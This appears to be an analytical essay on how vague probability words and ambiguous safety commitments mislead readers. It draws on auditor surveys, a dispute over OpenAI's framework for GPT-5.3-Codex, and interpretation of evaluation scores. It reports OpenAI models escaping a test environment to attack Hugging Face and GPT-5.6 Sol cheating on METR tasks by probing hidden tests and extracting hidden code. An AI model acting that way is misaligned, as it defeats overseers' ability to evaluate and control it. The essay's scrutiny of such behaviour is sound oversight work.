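Auditors are useful to study because accounting standards require them to act on probability words. The US standard on uncertain losses, SFAS 5, requires a company to record a loss that is "probable", mention one that is "reasonably possible" in a footnote, and do neither for one that is "remote". It defines these words with other words: a "probable" loss is likely to occur, and a "remote" one has a slight chance of occurring. The studies below concern such accounting terms, and none used an AI disclosure.

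For *Auditors interpretations of `in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, Shying surveyed 55 auditors, all managers or above, at large international firms in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. Each gave the minimum probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that they associated with each of 20 phrases. The table shows the average answer for six of the phrases, with the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical answer lay from the average) in brackets.

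| Phrase | Hong Kong | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 82.3 (14.3) | 93.4 (7.5) | 90.4 (12.3) |
| Probable | 62.4 (15.2) | 63.4 (14.0) | 62.0 (11.2) |
| Reasonably possible | 57.6 (17.1) | 55.4 (27.1) | 64.8 (12.3) |
| More likely than not | 54.0 (7.0) | 57.2 (9.9) | 56.6 (8.5) |
| Possible | 46.4 (13.9) | 45.9 (24.5) | 51.8 (17.4) |
| Remote | 8.6 (7.4) | 9.1 (12.5) | 12.5 (10.5) |

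Of the 20 phrases, only "virtually certain" showed a statistically significant difference between countries. Shying emphasises this result, but at the 5 per cent level, 20 tests would produce about one such difference by chance. The spread within each country seems more important. In Malaysia, the standard deviation for "reasonably possible" was 27 points, so people in the same profession and country could easily have disagreed about whether a 40 per cent chance qualified.

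On average, these auditors wanted a probability of about 50 per cent before they would call something "possible", a word that can also mean just "not impossible". If they read AI disclosures in the same way, a company that calls misuse "possible" when it means a 2 per cent chance would alarm them far more than it intended.

The international standard on uncertain losses defines "probable" as "more likely than not", yet the auditors' average minimum was 62.6 per cent for "probable" and 55.9 per cent for "more likely than not". Shying showed them the phrases in isolation, so they might have followed the definition if they had been applying the standard to a case. The gap still suggests that defining one verbal phrase with another is unreliable.

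Shying's question works less well for "remote" and, by extension, for "very low", because someone relying on a low rating needs to know the highest probability it could cover, not the lowest. The lowest probability should be zero or close to it, so the average answers of around 10 per cent for "remote" suggest that many auditors gave a typical value instead of a minimum.

Measuring disagreement in percentage points also understates the differences that matter most for rare disasters. On this measure, psychologists generally find that readers differ most on phrases near the middle of the scale and less on phrases near its ends. Readings of 0.1 and 5 per cent are only 4.9 points apart, well within the ordinary spread for "probable", but the second makes a catastrophe fifty times as likely. In Shying's survey, readings of "remote" varied widely relative to their average, with a standard deviation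 nearly as large as the average, or larger.

Auditors in Taiwan disagreed more widely. 杜 and 王 (2005), in *機率詞彙與審計判斷* (roughly, "probability words and audit judgement"), asked 196 auditors from 14 firms to assign probabilities to 39 phrases. The standard deviations ranged from 12.9 points for "reasonable certainty" to 29.6 for "significant doubt". Kendall's W, which measures agreement in how people rank the phrases, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.525. On a subset of phrases also used in an earlier study by Reimers, it was 0.50, compared with 0.88 in her study. The two studies differed in both language and country, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

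The Taiwanese researchers also checked whether auditors' interpretations affected their work. They told each auditor that a major customer's failure to pay was either "probable" or "remote" and asked how much the client should set aside for bad debts. The amounts differed significantly between the two words. But among auditors given the same word, the probability an auditor assigned to it did not predict the amount. The researchers suggest that the auditors may have interpreted the words differently when applying them to a case, or that auditors who interpreted a word the same way had different standards for how much to set aside. Either way, a survey of what "very low" means to reviewers would not reliably predict which of them will object to a model's release.

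The researchers also tested whether firms with more structured audit guidance had less internal disagreement. Of 39 correlations, two were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. They call this "some, though not strong" evidence, which seems to overstate the result.

Language is a further source of disagreement. Doupnik and Richter surveyed US accountants and two groups of German-speaking accountants, one of which judged the terms in German and the other in English. The three groups' answers differed significantly. Translation accounted for some of the differences, but the readers' own language and culture had a more pervasive effect, which appeared even when the German speakers read the English words. In a later study, Doupnik and a colleague found that German accountants were mostly more conservative than Americans, for instance about "probable". Such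 differences could affect the European AI Office, where people from many countries may read a system card that Californians wrote in English.

The subject and the stakes have less consistent effects. Doupnik and Richter report that Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) had audit managers interpret 23 phrases in an auditing context. For six of the phrases, the average interpretations were similar to those Reimers had found without context. The managers disagreed more about phrases for low probabilities than for high ones, which is a problem for safety reports because most of their ratings are low.

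Schultz and Reckers found in 1981 that the size of a potential loss affected how auditors interpreted the SFAS 5 terms. Jiambalvo and Wilner did not find an effect on disclosure decisions. If the effect is real, a reviewer might read "remote" differently when the harm is a pandemic than when it is a lawsuit, so their reading of how likely a risk is would partly reflect how serious it is. Schultz and Reckers also found that auditors' answers varied less after they had discussed the case in a group. An agency could easily have its reviewers do the same, although a group can agree on a reading that the company never intended.

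### When different readings change the decision

Suppose two auditors review the same report, which rates the risk of a catastrophe as "very low". Both apply a rule that tolerates a probability of up to 1 per cent a year. One auditor takes "very low" to mean 0.1 per cent and approves, while the other takes it to mean 5 per cent and refuses. They reach different decisions only because they interpret the phrase differently.

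Their readings conflict only because the tolerance lies between them. With a tolerance of 10 per cent both would approve, and with 0.01 per cent both would refuse. More generally, if a share *F* of all auditors would read the phrase as a probability within the tolerance, the chance that two auditors picked at random reach opposite decisions is

2 × *F* × (1 − *F*)

If 80 per cent of auditors read "very low" as 1 per cent or less, two auditors picked at random will disagree 32 per cent of the time about whether a "very low" risk meets a 1 per cent limit. Disagreement is most frequent, at 50 per cent, when the limit falls at the median reading. A vague phrase can therefore cause no disagreement in one decision but frequent disagreement in another with a stricter limit.

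The company and the auditor may have the same number in mind but apply it to different periods. If the company meant 0.1 per cent a month, and each month's risk is independent of the others, the probability over a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>12</sup>, or about 1.2 per cent. The auditor who approved because she took 0.1 per cent to be the yearly risk has then made a mistake.

One study found no sign that verbal terms harmed decisions. Capriotti and Waldrup (2005), in *Miscommunication Of Uncertainties In Financial Statements*, gave 81 loan officers and other commercial lending staff at a large regional bank a short description of a financially strong manufacturer seeking a loan. The lenders rated its riskiness from 0 to 5, learned that it might lose a lawsuit, and rated it again. Some read that the loss was "remote", "reasonably possible" or "probable". Others saw the range that auditors in Reimers'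 study had given for the word: 10 to 20 per cent, 50 to 70 per cent or 70 to 90 per cent.

The lenders who saw numbers raised their risk ratings by 1.38 points on average, and those who saw words raised theirs by 0.87, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. But the average decision on whether to grant the loan was identical in the two groups. Capriotti and Waldrup found no evidence that the vagueness of the SFAS 5 terms ultimately harms the people who use financial statements.

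This is weaker reassurance than it sounds. Each combination of format and probability had only 12 to 16 lenders, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also compared averages, so if half the lenders read "remote" as much lower than 10 to 20 per cent and half as much higher, their errors could cancel out even if they led to many wrong decisions. A yes-or-no choice also hides differences, because a change in perceived risk affects the choice only for lenders already close to refusing.

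In the study, the lenders' risk ratings varied almost as much when they had numbers, which suggests that wording is not the main reason readers differ. For the lowest level of risk, the standard deviation was 0.732 in both formats. The lenders evidently disagreed about how much a given chance of losing a lawsuit should worry a bank, and defining "remote" would not resolve that disagreement.

### Putting numbers beside the words

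The obvious remedy is for a company to write the number next to the phrase. Du, Stevens and McEnroe (2011) tested this on the US accounting terms in *Improving consistency in interpreting SFAS 5 probability phrases* and found that readers' interpretations varied less when the terms came with numerical values. However, the study covered only a handful of terms, and most of them describe probabilities far higher than those in AI risk reports.

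A developer would probably do better to repeat the number wherever the rating appears than to put a scale in an appendix, because a definition in a separate document may have little effect on readers who don't know it exists. The lenders in Capriotti and Waldrup's study read financial statements for a living, but when asked to pick the official definition of each term from a list of five, 61 per cent chose correctly for "remote", 32 per cent for "reasonably possible" and only 18 per cent for "probable".

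The range also has to be narrow enough for the decision. "Very low (below 5 per cent)" would help the two auditors little, because their tolerance of 1 per cent falls inside the range. "Very low (below 0.5 per cent a year)" would make the company's claim clear, and they could then examine whether the evidence supports it. Researchers have not agreed whether a single number or a range works better, according to Shying. For catastrophic risks a range seems preferable, since hardly anyone could defend a single number.

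The main objection to using numbers is that they can look more precise than the evidence justifies. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Anthropic's sabotage rating depends on a chain of judgements about the model's behaviour, its abilities and the company's monitoring, and a figure of 0.3 per cent could make those judgements look like a measurement.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem of false precision, though the objection is right to raise it. Anthropic grades its safeguards and other reassuring evidence as "strong", "moderate" or "weak" for each way that sabotage might occur. Suppose two "moderate" factors work independently. If "moderate" means that each prevents half of the harm, a quarter remains, but if each prevents 90 per cent, 1 per cent remains. To judge whether the total risk is acceptable, readers have to supply such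 figures themselves, and they know less about the safeguards than the company does.

A wide range can express uncertainty honestly. If a company's staff think the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent, they should write that. A regulator with a tolerance of 1 per cent would then know that the evidence does not settle whether the risk is within her limit, and could ask for more tests. She could not have learned this from the phrase "very low". The company can also state how it reached the range, for example by asking six specialists, so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

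If a disclosure replaced these words with a number such as "0.5 per cent", the number alone wouldn't show whether the writer found the figure comforting or worrying. Capriotti and Waldrup cite Teigen and Brun (1999), who argue that verbal phrases differ from numbers mainly because they suggest more clearly what the reader should conclude. "Very low" points towards reassurance and "not negligible" points towards taking precautions. Anthropic's phrase combines them, presumably because the company wants readers to draw both conclusions.

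Companies may also prefer words to numbers to make risks look smaller. In one experiment, lenders who read that a loss was "remote" raised their risk rating by 0.36 points, while those who read "10% to 20%" raised it by 0.90. There was no correct rating, so the numbers may have made lenders overreact, or the words may have made them complacent. Either way, an AI developer that expects regulators to respond as the lenders did has a reason to leave the numbers out.

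Numbers do not prevent every misunderstanding. Lenders raised their ratings less for a "probable" loss than for a "reasonably possible" one, and they did the same when the likelihoods were given as 70 to 90 per cent and 50 to 70 per cent. In interviews, some explained that they had assumed the company had already recorded such a likely loss in its accounts. They had understood the probability but guessed wrongly about what the other figures included. A reader of a risk report could make a similar mistake if she sees "0.5 per cent" and doesn't know whether the company calculated it before or after allowing for its safeguards.

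## Safety commitments that can be read in two ways

Whether a company has to add safeguards can depend on how a reader interprets one sentence of its safety framework. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording ambiguous. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the dispute could become the first test of California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

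These safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

### The disputed clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes the clause in a table that describes the risk and lists the safeguards for each capability threshold. For High cybersecurity capability, one safeguards entry is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by a reference to an appendix and the words "for large-scale internal deployment". Internal deployment means OpenAI's own use of the model. The entry sets no other condition.

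The first risk in the column is an increase in automated cyberattacks. The second arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model with both cyber and autonomy capabilities might get past the monitoring and sealed-off test environments that OpenAI uses to control it.

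On the broad reading, High cybersecurity capability alone requires the misalignment safeguards. On the narrow reading, OpenAI needs them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The table shows what each reading requires when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale.

| High cybersecurity capability | Long-range autonomy | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Required | Required |
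| Yes | No | **Required** | **Not required** |
| No | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| No | No | Not required | Not required |

The readings differ only for a model with High cybersecurity capability and no long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex.

The broad reading fits the safeguards column better. OpenAI put other conditions in that column, such as "for external deployment", so a reader would expect an autonomy condition there too if OpenAI had intended one. The framework also ties each set of safeguards to a capability threshold, and long-range autonomy is not part of the High threshold for cybersecurity.

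The narrow reading fits the whole row better. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so each should address a risk in the neighbouring column. The misuse safeguards address the risk of more cyberattacks by people. The misalignment safeguards address the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's control, a risk that OpenAI described as arising together with autonomy.

Another part of the framework could support either side. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy among its "research categories", abilities that it studies but does not yet track formally. One potential response listed for this category is to require a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capability in a tracked area. Taken literally, that covers every High model. But the entry is about autonomy, so the requirement may be meant only for autonomous models. The narrower reading seems more likely, because under the literal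 one a model that is High only in biology would need a misalignment safeguards report, even though the biology row lists no misalignment safeguards.

### A condition that OpenAI could not test reliably

Even on the narrow reading, OpenAI complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability and had to rely on proxy evaluations, which measure something easier to test that should go along with the ability. Its example was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes through a computer's command line. A model could do well on such tasks and still fail in an operation lasting several days, or do badly for reasons unrelated to persistence.

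Other results in the system card were mixed. OpenAI's Cyber Range test puts a model in an imitation computer network, where it has to plan and complete an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the new model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular, and OpenAI's imitation networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones.

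An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this. Like "found no evidence", the phrase would be true even if the tests could not have detected those capabilities.

OpenAI also used different standards of evidence for the two conditions. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but it treated the model as having it because it could not rule this out. It had no definitive evidence of long-range autonomy either, but it treated the model as lacking that capability. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, even the narrow reading would have required the safeguards.

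OpenAI could defend the difference by pointing out that the model had passed all three of its cybersecurity tests, whereas no test had given a comparable warning about autonomy. That defence depends on how well the tests measure the two abilities. The abilities also overlap by definition. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating complete cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets, and a model that could do so without human direction would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in this way.

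In practice the two readings differ mainly over who has to prove what. In an appendix, OpenAI accepts "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims that can show a model is sufficiently safe from misalignment, provided that evaluations of long-range autonomy support it. So even on the broad reading, OpenAI could use a model without building new safeguards if it first showed that the model wasn't autonomous. On the narrow reading, the duty doesn't arise until there is reason to think that the model is autonomous. Both readings would usually lead to the same result if there were a reliable test for autonomy, but without one, whoever has to prove the point will probably fail to.

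OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that it met the broad reading anyway. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the checks ran after the model had acted. OpenAI conceded that these checks would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### How the two sides argued

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

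Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, denied that the criteria were ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of claiming they were rather than admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it in time.

OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework could give the impression that any model with High cybersecurity capability needed the safeguards for internal deployment. It said it had intended the narrow reading and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

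Calvin is right that the safeguards column on its own contains no autonomy condition. But he seems to go too far in denying the ambiguity, because the words "in conjunction with" had been in the neighbouring column since April 2025, before the complaint. OpenAI's note is still weak evidence of what it meant in 2025, because by the time it wrote the note, the broad reading would have hurt the company. Drafts or emails from when staff wrote the table would be much better evidence.

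The Midas Project's point about timing is harder to answer. OpenAI noticed the problem before the release and could have fixed it with one sentence. Instead, it published its interpretation alongside the model, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

California's Attorney General has not publicly taken a side. In February the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Her July follow-up, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), discussed the dispute again but mentioned no enforcement action.

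By then, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. If he is right, the commitment required safeguards under either reading. The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had long-range autonomy in February.

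The attack also drew attention to another ambiguous phrase in the framework. At the "Critical" level, the one above High, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. The phrase could mean that the model must exploit flaws at every level, including the most severe, or that a flaw of any severity counts. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he accepted that the phrase left room for dispute. The framework's alternative test avoids this ambiguity because a model meets it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from a general goal. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether its models had reached Critical.

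### What happened to the text

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the disputed clause is still in effect. In August the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI may have changed its practice already, since its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment.

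OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is now a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It repeats the definition of High cybersecurity capability almost word for word as "Tier 2", but does not list safeguards alongside it. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations that reduce risk to acceptable levels. This vague promise removes the ambiguity about autonomy, but an outsider would find it harder to show that OpenAI had broken it.

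### "Treating as High" and "hits High"

The same release was also inconsistent about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "treating" the model as High as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that it qualified. On the same day, chief executive Sam Altman posted that the model was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

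A company that classifies a model as a precaution has decided to apply safeguards, but has not confirmed that the model meets the risk threshold. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) quoted both Altman's post and the company's caveat about evidence, but described the restrictions as reflecting OpenAI's view that the model had crossed a new risk threshold. Even a reader who has seen both statements could accept the stronger one.

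OpenAI considers good results on all three of its cybersecurity tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, so a model that fails one is probably not High, and a model that passes them all may or may not be. Suppose every High model passes, half of the others pass too, and an expert starts with a 20 per cent probability that a new model is High. After it passes, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33 per cent. Adding safeguards at that probability could be sensible, but the claim that the model "hits High" would probably be false.

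OpenAI has used more careful wording elsewhere, and its statements about successive models show how much the choice of verb can convey.

| Model and date | OpenAI's position | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Does not reach High | OpenAI judged the model to be below the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High | OpenAI could not rule out High |
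| Astra, early August 2026 | Cannot rule out Critical; not yet classified as Critical | Preliminary tests raised concern |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Now believed to meet Critical | OpenAI judged that the model had reached the threshold |

The wording for the oldest model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the August position, including the explicit statement that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company had gathered more evidence and run further evaluations before reaching its conclusion. A regulator following Astra could therefore tell when OpenAI's position changed from a precaution to a belief.

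She could not do the same for GPT-5.3-Codex if she relied on Altman's post. If she calculated that OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in just under seven months, from February to September, she would be comparing two different kinds of event. In February, OpenAI could no longer rule out High, whereas in September it concluded that a model had reached Critical. The interval is therefore a poor measure of how fast the models improved.

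A headline can also present a precaution as a prediction. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high'" capability. Axios quoted this in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The headline had some basis, since OpenAI did expect its models to keep improving, but planning for something that could happen is different from saying it is likely.

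Precautionary classification is still defensible, because companies that waited for proof would add safeguards too late. But a company should state its decision about safeguards separately from its belief about the model, for example by writing "we are applying High safeguards; we think it is more likely than not that the model is below High".

### Which reading counts in law

Under SB 53, the Attorney General could bring a case over GPT-5.3-Codex on the grounds that OpenAI did not comply with its own framework, or that it made misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. The law's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, so it does not excuse a company's failure to follow its framework.

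A case that OpenAI made misleading statements looks hard to make. Its claim to have complied relies on a reading with real support in the text, and it disclosed the ambiguity on the day of the release. The sentence most open to challenge is probably in the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cybersecurity capability. Someone who held the broad reading would think this included the misalignment safeguards, and would learn otherwise only from a note much further down. Altman's word "hits" was less precise than the system card, but it overstated the danger, and the company published the correction at the same time.

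A case over whether a developer complied with its framework is more plausible, because good faith would not be a complete defense. The court would have to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 does not specify whether the developer's intention or a reasonable reader's understanding controls. Companies facing penalties often argue that an unclear rule gave them no fair warning, but that argument is less persuasive when the company wrote the rule itself.

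The Attorney General would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February. Nolan described the framework's commitments as legally binding at the time, but in July called the document a voluntary commitment. By then OpenAI had designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework.

Calling the note a clarification helps OpenAI under SB 53, which allows a developer to change its framework but requires it to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the narrow reading was correct all along, the note did not change the framework, but if the broad reading was correct, OpenAI tried to amend its framework through a note in another document.

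A rule of contract law would favour the broad reading, but it probably does not apply directly because OpenAI published the framework on its own, without a contract. Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, when other rules of interpretation leave a contract uncertain, courts read it against the party that caused the uncertainty. That reasoning fits this dispute well, since only OpenAI could have fixed the wording. The rule could apply if a customer or a government agency wrote the framework into a contract.

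The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is even less forgiving of ambiguity. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a seller is liable if a claim conveys more than one meaning to reasonable consumers and one of those meanings is false. The commission doesn't have to show that the seller intended to deceive, and the seller can't defend itself by pointing to the true meaning. Under this standard, OpenAI's admission that its wording "could give the impression" of a wider duty would hurt the company, because it comes close to conceding that the broad reading was reasonable.

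The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC would probably struggle to show this in a case over the disputed clause, because few people who pay for a coding model have read the framework, and the safeguards concerned OpenAI's internal use, not the product they bought. The commission can consider how a claim's intended audience would understand it, but the most likely readers of a safety framework are researchers and officials, who are not buying anything. The FTC would have a stronger case if a business had chosen OpenAI because of its published safety rules.

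## Evaluation results and the gaps readers fill in

OpenAI based its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy on proxy tests, so anyone judging the claim had to decide how much to infer from them. Most published scores raise the same problem, because readers who want to know whether a model is dangerous have to guess at whatever the developer left out about how it got the score.

### From a score to a conclusion about risk

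Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives the results of a trial that tested whether the company's models help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a plan. The control group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models, while the test group had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25 per cent and the test group scored 63 per cent.

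Drawing a conclusion about risk from the 63 per cent score takes five steps, and the first is to establish what Anthropic tested. Participants wrote plans but did not make anything, so the trial covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The trial used Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not repeat it for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, and used the older result instead. Anthropic states this beside the score, but someone copying the figure into a briefing could easily leave the note out. When a report omits such details, readers tend to assume that the test covered the danger named in the test's title and the model under discussion.

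A test score depends partly on elicitation, which is how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability. Anthropic removed the safeguards, so refusals should not have lowered the score much. But performance also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages, so the score is often not the best the model can do. A reader who knows nothing about elicitation will probably assume that it is. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* cites a test of Opus 4.6 in which one experimental scaffold produced a 427-fold speed-up, against a threshold of 100-fold. A company that had tried only weaker scaffolds could have reported a much lower figure for the same model.

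Deloitte's rubric gave credit for partly correct plans, and the score was 63 per cent even though every participant made critical errors. If the rubric had counted only plans without a critical error, the score would have been zero. A reader who sees only the percentage may mistake it for the chance that a plan would work, which neither method measures.

Without the control group's score of 25 per cent, readers would compare the reported 63 per cent with zero, or with their own idea of what a search engine can do. Anthropic set its threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the control score, which here means 70 per cent. The reported score has a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If those 13 points mark the range of plausible scores, the true score could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 times the control score, so the trial does not settle whether it reached the threshold. Anthropic applies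 the stronger safeguards to Opus 4.6 anyway.

A threshold set as a ratio can also be impossible to reach. If the control group had scored 36 per cent or more, 2.8 times its score would have exceeded the maximum of 100 per cent. Every model would then have been "below the threshold", so readers would have learned nothing about the model from that result.

The last step is to infer real-world risk from the test result. Without guidance, readers usually assume that people outside the trial will do about as well as those in it. This could overstate the risk, because real attackers would also have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, or understate it, because they could take months instead of two days. The score alone doesn't show which difference matters more.

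Evaluators can make this last step explicit. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" and listed what the judgement depended on. METR had previously found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain risks, and it believed that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or what it could access. A regulator who later learned that the training incentives had changed would know to re-examine METR's conclusion.

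### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

One scoring choice can change a result enormously, even when the tester explains every step. METR summarises a model's ability at software tasks by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with more than 100 coding tasks, which take humans from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

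Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

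| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the interval barely narrows the estimate.

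The figures differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. If the curve is fairly flat, a modest change in the success rate moves the crossing point a long way. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.4, and a new scoring rule raises the success rate on 11.3-hour tasks from 50 to 70 per cent. The log-odds at that length rise from 0 to 0.85, so the curve now crosses 50 per cent about 0.85 / 0.4 = 2.1 doublings later, at roughly 49 hours, which is more than four times the original horizon.

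No scoring rule is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure measures what Sol achieves within the rules, but it could underestimate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success could overestimate Sol's ability, because copying an answer from hidden code doesn't show that a model could have written it. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also makes Sol look better than it is if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it would otherwise have failed.

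For a regulator concerned about whether Sol will evade controls, the relevant result is the cheating rather than the time horizon. She would do better to ask how often Sol cheated and how sophisticated the cheating was. But METR warns that the prompts in its software and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

Readers who saw only the 11.3-hour figure could misread it. Transformer noted that it puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The comparison applies METR's usual rule to all three models, but that rule lowers a model's result more the more it cheats. A simpler mistake is to think that Sol can run continuously for 11.3 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure this. The figure also doesn't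 mean that Sol can be relied on for tasks of that length, since it would fail half of them.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. A reader who inferred low risk from the 11.3-hour figure would have agreed with METR, but for a reason METR rejects. The 270-hour figure is equally weak evidence of danger.

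Readers also make assumptions about who controlled the text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR describes an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. It still warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

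### "No evidence of the ability" and "evidence of no ability"

A finding of "no evidence" is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test was highly sensitive, meaning it was very likely to reveal the ability in a model that has it.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can give meaningful help with a biological weapon. The company's test raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of models that lack the ability, and it finds nothing for this one. How far she should lower her estimate depends on the test's sensitivity:

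| Sensitivity of the test | Chance that the model has the ability after the test finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 2% |

The first figure is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95), and the others are calculated the same way. The regulator learns almost nothing from the weakest test.

A long list of tests may not help either. If ten tests each have a sensitivity of 20 per cent and their errors are independent, at least one of them will detect the ability 89 per cent of the time. But if all ten miss it for the same reason, such as a poor scaffold, together they are no more sensitive than one. Readers who count the tests in a system card are assuming that the errors are independent, probably without realising it.

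The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be almost 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That may be harmless when a user has one try, but it is not when the user can easily try again. Even a 5 per cent success rate would give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

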